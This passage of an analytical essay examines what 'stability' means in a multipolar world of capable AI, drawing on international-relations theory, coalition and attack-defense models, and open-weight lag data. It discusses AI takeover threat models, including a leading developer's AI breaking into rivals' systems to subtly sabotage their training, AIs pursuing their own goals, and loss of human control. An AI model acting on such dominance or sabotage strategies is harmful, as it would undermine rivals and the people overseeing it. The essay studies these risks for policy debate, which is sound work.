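# What "stability" means in a world where many actors hold capable AI

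## What "stable" and "multipolar" have meant

Political scientists call a world multipolar when it has three or more great powers of comparable strength, as Europe did before 1945. Writers on AI have borrowed the term for a future in which many states, companies or smaller groups hold highly capable AI and none of them controls the rest. Whether that future would be stable matters for choices that governments and developers already face, chiefly whether developers should publish their strongest models for anyone to run. But "stable" has at least three meanings in this debate, so people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether that future would be stable.

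"Stable" can mean that independent actors last or that they do not fight. Suppose Ines and Tom advise the same minister in the autumn of 2026. Both know that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Both accept the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Allowing for leaks and sudden breakthroughs, both also expect that by 2046 a dozen states and companies will each run AI that nobody else can switch off, and that two of the dozen will have fought a terrible war and survived it. Ines calls this future stable because the same dozen remain,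 while Tom calls it unstable because of the war. More facts about AI would not settle their disagreement, because they mean different things by "stable".

### Poles and singletons

A power center, or pole, is an actor that can act on its own and survive without another actor's permission. A world with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. The count includes only actors of comparable weight.

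The American theorist Kenneth Waltz held that a great power's rank depends on a combination of population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, political stability and political competence. There is no formula for combining these, so careful people disagree about how many great powers there are. In his 1993 essay *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, later published in a Turkish journal as *Uluslararası Politikanın Değişen Yapısı* (Waltz 2008), he argued that bipolarity had survived the Soviet collapse in an altered form, because Russia could still look after itself and no new great power had yet emerged. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), describes the whole period since the end of the Cold War as unipolar, including the years Waltz was writing about.

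Monteiro defines a unipolar world as a system of legally equal states with a single great power that has no competitors. The system remains anarchic, meaning that the great power's advantage is too incomplete for it to run everyone else's affairs. It can also contain lesser power centers. Monteiro lists eight nuclear-armed countries besides the United States, from China to North Korea, that can deter even the strongest state because each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. If the leading state came to control the external behavior of all others, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy.

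The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, coined the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. It could also arise without a conqueror, if every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values, or if a self-enforcing moral code spread until nobody gained by staying outside it. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, much as a liberal democracy does.

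Writers on AI safety often use "multipolar" as the opposite of "singleton". *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that standard the Cold War was multipolar, and so were the 1990s on Monteiro's count. This looser usage is harmless if the only worry is a takeover, but it causes confusion when someone cites a finding about bipolar or multipolar systems from the study of war, because those researchers were counting great powers. Below, "multipolar" therefore keeps its narrower sense of three or more poles of comparable weight.

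### Open weights and degrees of openness

A trained AI model's abilities depend on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 corporate and institutional signatories by early August, describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure.

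AI models range from closed to open. The most closed are kept secret and used only in-house by their developers. Others are available through paid access, where customers send requests over the internet and the developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw the service. Models with open weights and a permissive license are near the open end. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out that a developer may also publish the code that runs a model while withholding the weights, or share the weights with thin documentation or a gated license. The OECD's *AI openness* explains that "open source", a term from software, fits AI badly because of such mixed cases.

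Some moves along this scale are harder to reverse than others. A company can end paid access at any time, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of people have copied. The letter's signatories favor open release, but they concede that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of release according to assessed risk, adds that users can bypass the safeguards built into such models through fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data they choose.

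### How a definition from 1964 came apart

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, two political scientists at Yale and Michigan, gave the fullest early definition of a stable international system. For Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, stability is the probability that four things hold together:

1. the system keeps all of its essential characteristics;
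2. no single nation becomes dominant;
3. most members of the system continue to survive;
4. large-scale war does not occur.

Since this is a probability, a system can be more or less stable. But a single probability for all four conditions doesn't show which one is in danger. Two worlds could each have a 60 percent chance of meeting all four, with the danger almost entirely from war in one and from conquest by a single state in the other. They are equally stable by the definition, but hardly anyone would recommend the same policy for both.

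The third condition requires only that most members survive, so a system can count as stable while a few of them disappear. Deutsch and Singer saw this and defined stability separately for a single nation, as the probability that it keeps its political independence and its territory without any significant probability of having to fight for survival. A small country might reasonably care only about that probability.

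Bundling the four conditions made sense to them because they expected all four to occur together. They argued that a move from two poles toward many should make wars rarer and less intense. If that is right, there is little need to ask which condition one cares about most.

Waltz changed his definition of stability over time, as Monteiro sets out in a footnote. In 1964, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, he required both that a system be durable and that adjustment within it be peaceful. By 1979, in *Theory of International Politics*, he had dropped peace and kept durability. In the 1993 essay he said he had been wrong to conflate peace with stability and had been correcting the mistake since.

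Waltz argued that people habitually blame the outbreak of a great war on the instability of the system, yet a system that survives a great war has shown that it can last. The multipolar system of great powers had existed for some three centuries. Twelve great powers appeared in it over that time, with some rising to replace others as they weakened. Seven remained at the start of the Second World War and two at the end. Waltz therefore concluded that the multipolar world had been highly stable and also prone to war, while the bipolar world that replaced it was highly peaceful and less stable. Those three centuries of recurring war count heavily against multipolarity under his 1964 definition, but are the best evidence for it under his 1979 definition. Ines and Tom disagree over the same two ideas of stability that Waltz held at different times over thirty years.

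The revised usage did not last. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, William Wohlforth (1999) argued that American predominance was both durable and peaceful, returning to Waltz's older framework, in which stability requires both. Faced with so many definitions, Monteiro avoided the concept of stability and asked separately how long a unipolar system will last and how peaceful it is while it lasts.

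Separating durability from peacefulness revealed that scholars had argued at length over how long American predominance would last but had said almost nothing systematic about whether it was peaceful. Monteiro counted the United States at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the end of the Cold War. He did not dispute that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but he argued that wars between that power and weaker states, or among weaker states, are still wars. Calling a system "peaceful" therefore requires specifying whose wars count. In his later book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro took up durability separately and argued that in a nuclear world it depends on the leading state's strategy.

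Iwona Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020), in *Stabilność systemu międzynarodowego*, a Polish review of classical theories of international stability, also found that theorists who analyzed the same problems often reached different or even opposite conclusions. She attributes this to their starting assumptions and to simplified models. The history above suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the disagreement, which is that the theorists did not all mean the same thing by "stability".

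### Three readings, four kinds of power center

Monteiro's solution works in a journal article but is less likely to work in a public argument about AI, where people will keep saying "stable" whatever scholars advise. The next best option is for writers to separate the word's meanings and say which one they mean.

Read as *persistence*, stability means that many independent power centers continue to exist. This reading includes Deutsch and Singer's conditions about dominance and survival. It is also close to what Waltz came to mean by durability, though he was asking whether a system keeps the same number of poles. Neither persistence nor Waltz's durability requires the same actors to last. Read as *peace*, stability means that there is no major war among the power centers. Read as *plurality*, it means that different values and ways of life last and keep real influence.

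Unlike the others, plurality does not appear in the 1964 list. One could count it as an "essential characteristic" of the system, but that phrase can cover nearly anything. A changed version of the forecast that Ines and Tom share shows what the list leaves out. In this version, the dozen holders of AI all still exist in 2046 and no war has taken place, but their populations have come to rely on very similar AI models for teaching, legal advice and moral guidance, and most older traditions survive only as costume and cuisine. Ines and Tom can now both call the world stable, but someone who cares that different ways of life continue would say that it has lost what was most worth keeping.

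That concern has two main sources outside the study of war. One is the old problem in political philosophy of how people with lastingly different faiths and moral outlooks can live under common institutions without one outlook crushing the others. The other is writing on lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as one set of values or rulers, becomes very hard to reverse. In that writing, stability can be something to fear. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough technology for surveillance and mind control might be "perpetually stable", since it could stop any internal challenge from arising. He would also count all advanced cultures and their basic goals together as one agency if those goals came to be the same, however many governments the cultures had.

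Within all three readings, people also differ on *whose* independence, wars or values they mean. They could mean those of states, firms, communities (a town, a church, a profession, the speakers of a minority language) or individuals.

The dispute over open weights in July 2026 shows two of these counts side by side. The signatories of Microsoft's letter warn against leaving a critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" and ask policymakers to keep the frontier plural. They mostly have companies and their customers in mind. Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wanted governments to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop the industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,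 open or closed. The chip proposal, at least, is about which states hold power. The two sides were in good part counting different things, so a reader could accept both descriptions of the world even though they seem to contradict each other about concentration.

Communities and individuals come up less often in that exchange, although open weights are by definition available to them. The definition of a power center leaves open whether a person with a downloaded model could act and survive without anyone's permission.

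### For how long, and against what?

A claim that an arrangement is "stable" is incomplete without a time span and a list of the shocks the arrangement is supposed to survive, even if the sense of "stable" and the kind of actor are already specified.

The oldest formal model in the field makes this exact. According to Krzyżanowska-Skowronek, the first person to formulate a concept of stability for the social sciences was Lewis Fry Richardson, who in the 1930s described an arms race between two hostile states with a pair of equations:

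dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, α and β measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and g and h represent grievances that do not depend on armament. The race is at equilibrium when both rates of change are zero. The equilibrium is stable, meaning that the two states return to it after a disturbance, when αβ is greater than kl, or roughly when restraint outweighs reaction.

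Suppose, for illustration, that α and β are 1 per year and k and l are 0.5. Then αβ is 1 and kl is 0.25, so the equilibrium is stable. If a scare makes both states buy the same amount of extra weaponry, half of the excess is gone after about 1.4 years. Now suppose that a new kind of weapon makes each state more nervous about the other, and k and l rise to 1.2. Then kl is 1.44, and with any standing grievance the armaments climb without limit. The original system could recover from a burst of buying but not from this increase in how strongly the states react to each other, so whether it was "stable" depends on which shock is meant.

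Deutsch and Singer note that their argument leaves out the effects of any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. Rapid progress in AI may well be such a change, and if it is, their conclusion about multipolar systems needs a fresh argument before it can be applied to a world of capable AI. In their model, even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, though tight bipolar systems are considerably less stable in both the short and the long run. They hoped a more multipolar world would give people time to find a more dependable basis for order.

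The same system can look stable over one time span and unstable over another. Deutsch and Singer cite the historian Arnold Toynbee's account of the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. At that average rate of about three losses per decade, most of the system would still have been intact after ten years but gone after two centuries. The claims in this literature cover very different periods. Waltz predicted in 1964 that bipolarity would last to the end of the century, Wohlforth expected no state to match the United States for "many decades", and Bostrom's locked-in singleton could last forever.

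For AI the relevant periods may be short. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a claim about who will hold an advantage over five years must remain true through roughly eight to fifteen such lags. The shocks also differ from those of 1964, and include a sudden lead for one developer, the theft or release of the strongest weights, and the failure of a company on which many others depend. Amodei worries about biology in particular, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defense takes years to build, so a world that could withstand all the other shocks might still not withstand this one.

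Ines's full claim is that all twelve holders will still be running their own AI in 2046, even if one gains a year's lead and the strongest weights leak. Tom's is that no two of the twelve will fight a major war before 2046 under the same conditions. Given the forecast they share, both should accept Ines's claim and reject Tom's.

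## The first reading: many independent power centers persist

Ines calls a world stable even after two of its power centers have fought a terrible war, because wars end and the survivors can repair part of the damage. If one actor gets rid of all its rivals, no one else is left to repair anything.

### Why rivals are worth keeping

Every government and company makes mistakes, and some abuse their power. Rivals help with both problems. A country that sees its neighbor do better under a different policy has evidence that its own policy is wrong. People who suffer under one ruler can flee to another or seek help there, and a ruler who wants to coerce other countries has to expect resistance. In a world with a single power center, these checks exist only if that center allows them.

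AI could make outside rivals matter more by weakening the checks inside a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them. A ruler whose army and bureaucracy consisted of obedient AI would not face that risk. The ruler could also save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies, so loyalty would never fade as it does across human generations. Other power centers may be the only remaining check on such a regime.

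*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, makes a related argument about AI systems that pursue their own goals. It supposes that each new powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be aligned and can speak up for people. Humans might also keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in world politics.

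The argument depends on the AIs differing from one another. If each of twenty AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If they all come from the same training method and would share any flaw in it, the probability stays at 10 percent however many there are. One aligned system among twenty may also be too few, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could need a critical mass of them. They also accept that long wars among AIs could kill people as bystanders, so their preference for many powers is tentative. Even so, having more than one try is valuable, because a faulty first system need not determine the future if better ones arrive later and the rest of the world can contain it in the meantime.

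Persistence makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. A dozen rulers could each mistreat their own people while leaving one another alone, and competition among them might erode the values people hoped to protect. But someone who cares mainly about peace or plurality still has reason to care about persistence, because a lone winner could end either one at will.

### Who survives in a balance of power

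In a simplified mathematical model, rivals can last even when no authority protects them. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) models states that each hold some of a single resource and have nobody to enforce their agreements. Niou and Ordeshook found at least one such world in which a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty, and they compared it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Their result shows that anarchy doesn't have to end in conquest, but not how likely conquest is in the real world. An earlier version of their theory, from the 1980s, leaves out the sequence of moves and shows more plainly which states survive and why.

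In that static version, each actor holds part of a fixed total of one resource, which it both wants and fights with. A coalition wins if it holds more than half the total, and it can then take as much as it likes from everyone outside it. A winning coalition is *minimal* if the loss of any one member would stop it from winning.

A *threat* is a plan by a winning coalition to redivide the resources so that its members gain at the expense of others, who may lose everything. The threatened actor can reply with a *counterthreat*. This is a different division, backed by a different winning coalition, that at least one member of the threatening coalition finds just as attractive. The threatened actor can also give up some of its resources to persuade someone to abandon the threat. All the actors look ahead, so none will join a coalition that would leave another member with more than half the resources,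 because that member could then take everything.

An actor is *essential* if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. Niou and Ordeshook proved two theorems about such a system:

1. Every actor survives exactly when every actor is essential.
2. The division of resources is stable only when one actor holds exactly half.

The theorem about survival is the one closest to persistence. Any winning coalition that includes an inessential actor would also win without it, so its partners lose nothing by dropping it, and they gain its resources. An essential actor belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose without it, so it has something to offer when others threaten it.

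The theorem about division sounds stranger, because it implies that resources stay put only when one actor has exactly half. The others together also have exactly half, which is not *more* than half, so they cannot win against it. The first actor cannot grow either, because it needs a partner to win anything, and any partner can see that a further gain would give the first actor more than half. In every other division, some coalition can make a threat that shifts resources, even if no actor is eliminated.

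Now suppose five actors hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The actor with 120 wins with any single partner, reaching 170 with a 50 or 160 with a 40. The four smaller actors can also win with their combined 180, but only if all four join, since without one of the 40s they have 140. Each of the five belongs to some minimal winning coalition, so all five are essential.

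Suppose the actor with 120 units and an actor with 50 plan to eliminate an actor with 40 and share what it has. The threatened actor can offer the leader 30 units. That would bring the leader to 150, exactly half the total, which is the most the others would let it have after a war. The leader would then have no reason to attack, and the threatened actor would survive with 10 units.

If four actors instead hold 100, 90, 80 and 10 units, the total is 280 and the threshold for winning is 140. Any two of the three large actors can reach it together, but the smallest actor and the leader have only 110 between them. The smallest actor therefore belongs to no minimal winning coalition, and if the actors with 100 and 90 agree to split its 10 units, it has nothing to offer either of them. Nor can it protect itself by bringing the leader up to half the total, because that would take 40 units.

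The smallest actor's position can improve without any effort on its part. If the actors with 100 and 90 threaten the one with 80 instead, that actor can save itself by giving 40 units to the leader. The holdings become (140, 90, 40, 10). The leader now has exactly half the total and needs only one partner, which can be any of the others. The smallest actor, which was exposed before, is now essential with the same 10 units.

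### Counting powers does not show who is safe

People who worry about concentration often reach for a single number. A common one is the *effective number of powers*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first actor's share of the total, s₂ the second's, and so on. If five actors hold equal shares, N is 5. N falls as the shares become more unequal. For (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), the shares are 0.40, 0.167, 0.167, 0.133 and 0.133, their squares add up to about 0.251, and N is about 4.0.

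| Holdings | Effective number of powers | Who can be eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | 4.0 | nobody |
| 100, 90, 80, 10 | 3.2 | the actor with 10 |
| 140, 90, 40, 10 | 2.7 | nobody |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 10 | 5.3 | the actor with 10 |

A higher effective number of powers does not guarantee that every actor survives. Everyone survives in the table's most concentrated world, which has 2.7 effective powers, but in the safest-looking world, which has 5.3, the others can eliminate one actor. An actor's size is no better a guide to whether it survives. If four actors have 70 units each and a fifth has 5, the fifth is essential, because two of the large actors have only 140 of the 285 units and need its 5 to pass half the total, 142.5. A small country therefore could not judge whether it was safer if it knew only that the effective number of AI powers had risen from three to five.

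The model leaves out much of what keeps small states alive. In it, attackers lose nothing by fighting, so an actor with 10 units can't survive by making an attack on it too damaging to be worthwhile. The nuclear-armed countries on Monteiro's list survive alongside a far stronger United States in this way. The threshold of one half is also artificial. If defense is easy, an attacker may need several times its victim's strength, and if a surprise attack can disable everybody at once, much less than half may be enough. The model is still useful for asking, about each actor, whether anybody needs it in order to win.

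### When the leader outgrows the rest

The static model is hard to apply to AI mainly because its resources change hands but never grow. With fixed resources, the leader needed a partner for every gain, but a leader that can grow doesn't need anyone's consent. If the leader of the five actors grows from 120 to 190 while the other four still hold 180 between them, the total rises to 370. The leader then has more than half, which is 185, and wins alone. The other four have become inessential without losing any resources, and the effective number of powers is still 3.1.

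If all five grow, whether the leader passes half depends on the difference in growth rates. It does so once its size relative to the other four combined has risen by 50 percent. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing power at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If the leader grew at Anthropic's rate and the other four at OpenAI's, it would pass half in about seventeen months.

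Slower divergence has reordered economies before. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the American economy would have been about the size of Germany's in 2020 if it had grown by 1.5 percent a year since 1950 instead of around 3. That took seventy years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also explains how a leader could pull away even if every actor follows the same path and the leader is merely further along it. Suppose the size of an economy at time t is

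E(t) = e^(tⁿ)

and that the leader is one unit of time ahead. With n = 1, this is ordinary exponential growth, and the leader is always e times as large as a follower, or about 2.7 times. With n = 2, growth is faster than exponential, and the ratio between them is e^((t+1)² − t²), which simplifies to e^(2t+1). It is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The lead in time has stayed the same, and the lead in size has exploded.

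If that leader has four equal followers, it holds more than half of the total once it is more than four times the size of each. With n = 2, it reaches that point almost at once, at about t = 0.19. With n = 1 it never does, and its share stays at about 40 percent, like the 120 out of 300 in the first example. Whether the leader gains a majority therefore depends heavily on whether growth merely continues or speeds up as it goes.

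Industrial growth might speed up, partly because robots could build the factories that build robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy case in which automated factories can double themselves in two years and put three quarters of their output into expansion, so the stock doubles roughly every two and a half years. Permit rules would slow this down in some countries, and a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry. If a country with a fifth of the world's industry doubled its output every year while all the others took two and a half years, it would pass half in a little over three years, even if it didn't have the best AI. An early leader could also use a temporary advantage to buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, or to build solar farms on the high seas, before others saw what those were worth.

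These are possible mechanisms, and the growth rates in them are assumptions. But they show that someone who expects very fast and uneven growth has no reason to be reassured by the theorem about survival.

### What a decisive strategic advantage would take

A leader strong enough to dominate all its rivals combined has what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage. In the static model, this means holding more than half of the total. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect the first builder of superintelligent AI to gain such an advantage, and calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters reason that once AI does most AI research, progress compounds and any gap between the leader and the others widens. They expect the leader to use its AI to develop weapons, including cyberweapons and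 missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It would then disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and stop their AI programs.

The doctrine also assumes that the leader's AI will keep obeying the leader. Amadori and colleagues treat the contrary view, that humanity would lose control of such a system, as a separate doctrine. If that view is right, the AI itself might be the only survivor.

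The gap widens if each improvement in AI makes the next one proportionally easier, but if each gain takes more work than the last, the leader slows down and others catch up. Experience with training language models suggests diminishing returns, since developers have to multiply the computing power each time to get the same drop in a model's prediction errors. This is only indirect evidence about AI that improves AI, because such AI might find better methods instead of using more resources.

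How long each round of improvement takes, relative to the leader's head start, also matters. Suppose training a successor takes four months and each successor is twice as capable as the last. A leader with a year's head start can complete three rounds, becoming eight times as capable, before its nearest rival reaches the leader's starting point. If the head start is only seven weeks, the leader can't complete even one round in that time. Improvements that need no new training run, such as better software around an existing model, could come much faster, though nobody knows how much capability they can add.

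The leader then has to turn its better AI into dominance before the others close the gap. The quickest route is probably to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their training runs, perhaps subtly enough that the rivals blame their own mistakes. A lead of a few months is too short to buy up all the chips or win political power, because even a company with an excellent product needs time to accumulate money, and elections come only every few years.

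If the leader doesn't defeat its rivals quickly but keeps growing faster than they do, they can combine against it. A leader that would beat any one of them can still lose to several at once. In strategy games with many human players, as soon as one player starts to pull far ahead, the others ally against that player, and the alliances often settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. A world of capable AIs could reach a similar balance and stay there for a long time.

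I find this reply convincing for a leader with 120 units out of 300, but it fails against one with 190 out of 370. Between those points, whether it works depends on how quickly the others act and whether they stay united. The four smaller actors in the example win only if all four join, whereas the leader needs to win over only one. In the static model, the tempted actor could at least make sure that the leader stopped at half. With growth, a bargain that leaves the leader at exactly half lets it exceed half later. The payment of 30 units that saved the threatened actor earlier would now speed up its ruin. The remaining option is for the others to attack while they still can, which would preserve the independent power centers but end the peace.

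### Attack, defense and the lag between them

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set aside resources and coalitions and look only at time. In their simplest model, two AIs become able to act strategically one after the other. The leader prepares an attack that would disable its rival for good, and the rival prepares a defense that would stop any attack. Call the time needed for the attack A, the time needed for the defense D, and the lag between the two AIs L. The leader ends up alone if

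A < L + D

The defender has to be faster than the attacker by at least the length of the lag. If the defense alone takes longer than the attack, the leader wins however small its head start. The leader also wins if the lag alone is longer than the attack. The probability of a single winner is sensitive to these times. In one of the paper's illustrations, the times are uncertain, with averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defense, and the probability is about 0.3 percent. By the same formula, cutting the average attack time from 30 to 20 raises it to about one in three.

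In this model, it makes no difference how quickly the AIs develop before they can act, as long as both take equally long. This conflicts with the argument about accelerating growth, in which the same lag becomes an ever larger gap in strength, because in the simple model only timing determines whether an attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the result would not hold if relative strength also affected the outcome. If strength does matter, then the inequality is too favorable to the laggard.

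They suspect that attack is quicker than defense, at least when both sides invest little. If attacker and defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both found the same one. With enough investment, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and can gain the advantage. There is recent evidence for both parts of this view. Attack was faster in a case described by a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. For defense, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That is over three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that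 finds such flaws on its own. The increase is partly good news because defenders can fix a flaw once they know of it.

An AI that could win might still prefer not to try. In a richer version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects more value from attacking than from leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks whenever its chance of success is above 60 percent. A leader that is 92 percent sure of winning would be deterred only if it valued a failed attack at −400 or lower. Deterrence can work, but the punishment for failure has to be severe and the leader has to believe in it.

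Adding more rivals helps even if they never form a coalition, because the attacker must split its effort and beat every one of them. If it has a 92 percent chance against each of eleven rivals and the chances are independent, it beats them all about 40 percent of the time. Its odds are better than that if all eleven run the same software, because one flaw could expose them all. Uncertainty about who is ahead also helps. An AI that might be behind is less likely to succeed in an attack and more vulnerable to one, so it has reason to spend its time on defense.

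The models leave out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that a laggard that makes concessions gets nothing lasting in return, since a growing leader can still attack later from a better position. They allow that trade might change this if the leader stood to lose a lot by breaking a deal. The models seem to favor having more AI projects, which would mean shorter lags and more rivals for any attacker. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein caution that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to hold off building dangerous systems or to catch one that went wrong.

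### How long leads have lasted so far

Publicly available models no longer stay in the lead for long. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the top model changed seventeen times after February 2024 and that each one typically led for about seven weeks. Because this counts models separately, a developer that replaces its own leading model can stay ahead for longer.

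Lower-ranked models have also moved closer to the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so this is not just a few companies releasing more models. Developers also improved most where they were weakest. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

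On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers by usage grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. This number uses the same formula as the table above and has the same weakness. It shows that customers spread their requests more widely, but we can infer little from that about which developers could survive an attempt to crush them.

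Raman and colleagues also offer a model in which followers close such gaps if returns to investment diminish for everyone and the followers' improvements go toward the areas where they trail. The dominance doctrine depends on the assumption that returns do not diminish in this way once AI does the research. The gaps have narrowed since July 2024, as one would expect under diminishing returns, but this doesn't show whether returns will keep diminishing. Votes on chat answers may also stop distinguishing two models when one is much better at research.

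The lags between countries are longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In the model of attack and defense, if a defense takes a week, a developer seven weeks behind survives any attack that takes more than eight weeks to prepare. A country seven months behind is safe only if the attack takes more than seven months and a week to prepare. So the same technology could leave a dozen American companies secure from one another but China exposed to the leading company.

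The length of a lag depends on how one measures it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, puts downloadable models four to six months behind the best closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure probably better reflects general ability. Other published lags may well be too short for the same reason. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would miss the lead of a developer that kept its best system for its own research.

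Computing power is the most obvious resource for AI development, and no developer is close to having half of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Starting from 15 percent, a developer that grew fourfold a year while everyone else grew threefold would need about six years to reach half. However, developers rent much of this computing power. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. These suppliers may have more control over it than the developers who rent it.

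AI computing power is far more concentrated when counted by country. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. American companies together probably own well over half already, so if they acted as one, every other country would be inessential under the static model. China is in no danger of elimination today, because it has nuclear weapons and a vast industrial base, and computing power is so far only one source of strength. The dominance doctrine is in effect a prediction that computing power will become the decisive source.

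### What would settle whether many can last

The most telling evidence would come from a period when AI does most of the research at the leading developers. There are signs that such a period is approaching. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, though this measures research inputs rather than results. If typical leads grew from weeks to a year or more as research was automated, and followers stopped gaining ground where they were weakest, the dominance doctrine would look much stronger. If leads stayed short through several generations of models built mainly by AI, it would be hard to keep believing that a small head start becomes unbeatable.

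Model rankings contain no evidence about attack and defense, so it would have to come from other sources. It would need to show how long a leading AI takes to break into a well-defended rival, how long the rival takes to fix the vulnerabilities, and whether the same attack works on everyone. The Firefox case is one small measurement, in which attackers had the advantage. That advantage would mostly disappear if users received fixes within hours of their publication.

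A harder problem is that the two protections described above conflict. Rivals can combine against a leader only if they can see who is ahead and by how much, preferably well before the leader reaches half. But an AI that cannot tell whether it is ahead has good reason to defend instead of attack, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor more uncertainty about rivals' capabilities. If inspectors published an accurate ranking, they would help the leader's rivals unite, but they would also tell the leader that it was in a position to attack. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a coalition can form faster than a leader can prepare an attack, and nobody has measured how long either takes.

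## The second reading: no major war

Ines could accept a war that stops a leader from outgrowing its rivals, but Tom could not, because persistence is measured by the number of actors, and wars kill people.

### What one war can cost

The political scientist John Mearsheimer estimates in *Back to the Future* (1990) that about 50 million Europeans died in the two world wars. Europe's two wars between 1945 and 1990, in Hungary and Cyprus, killed at most 15,000 people. At 7,500 deaths each, more than six thousand such wars would be needed to match the death toll of the world wars. A policy that prevents many small wars can therefore still be bad if it makes a very large war slightly more likely.

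Nuclear weapons make the worst case much worse. Ines's point that survivors can repair the damage holds for the Second World War, after which Germany and Japan were rich again within a generation, but not for a war that kills most people in the countries fighting it and ruins harvests elsewhere. Such a war would also threaten what matters under the other two readings, because it could wipe out whole power centers, and an occupying army can end a way of life within months.

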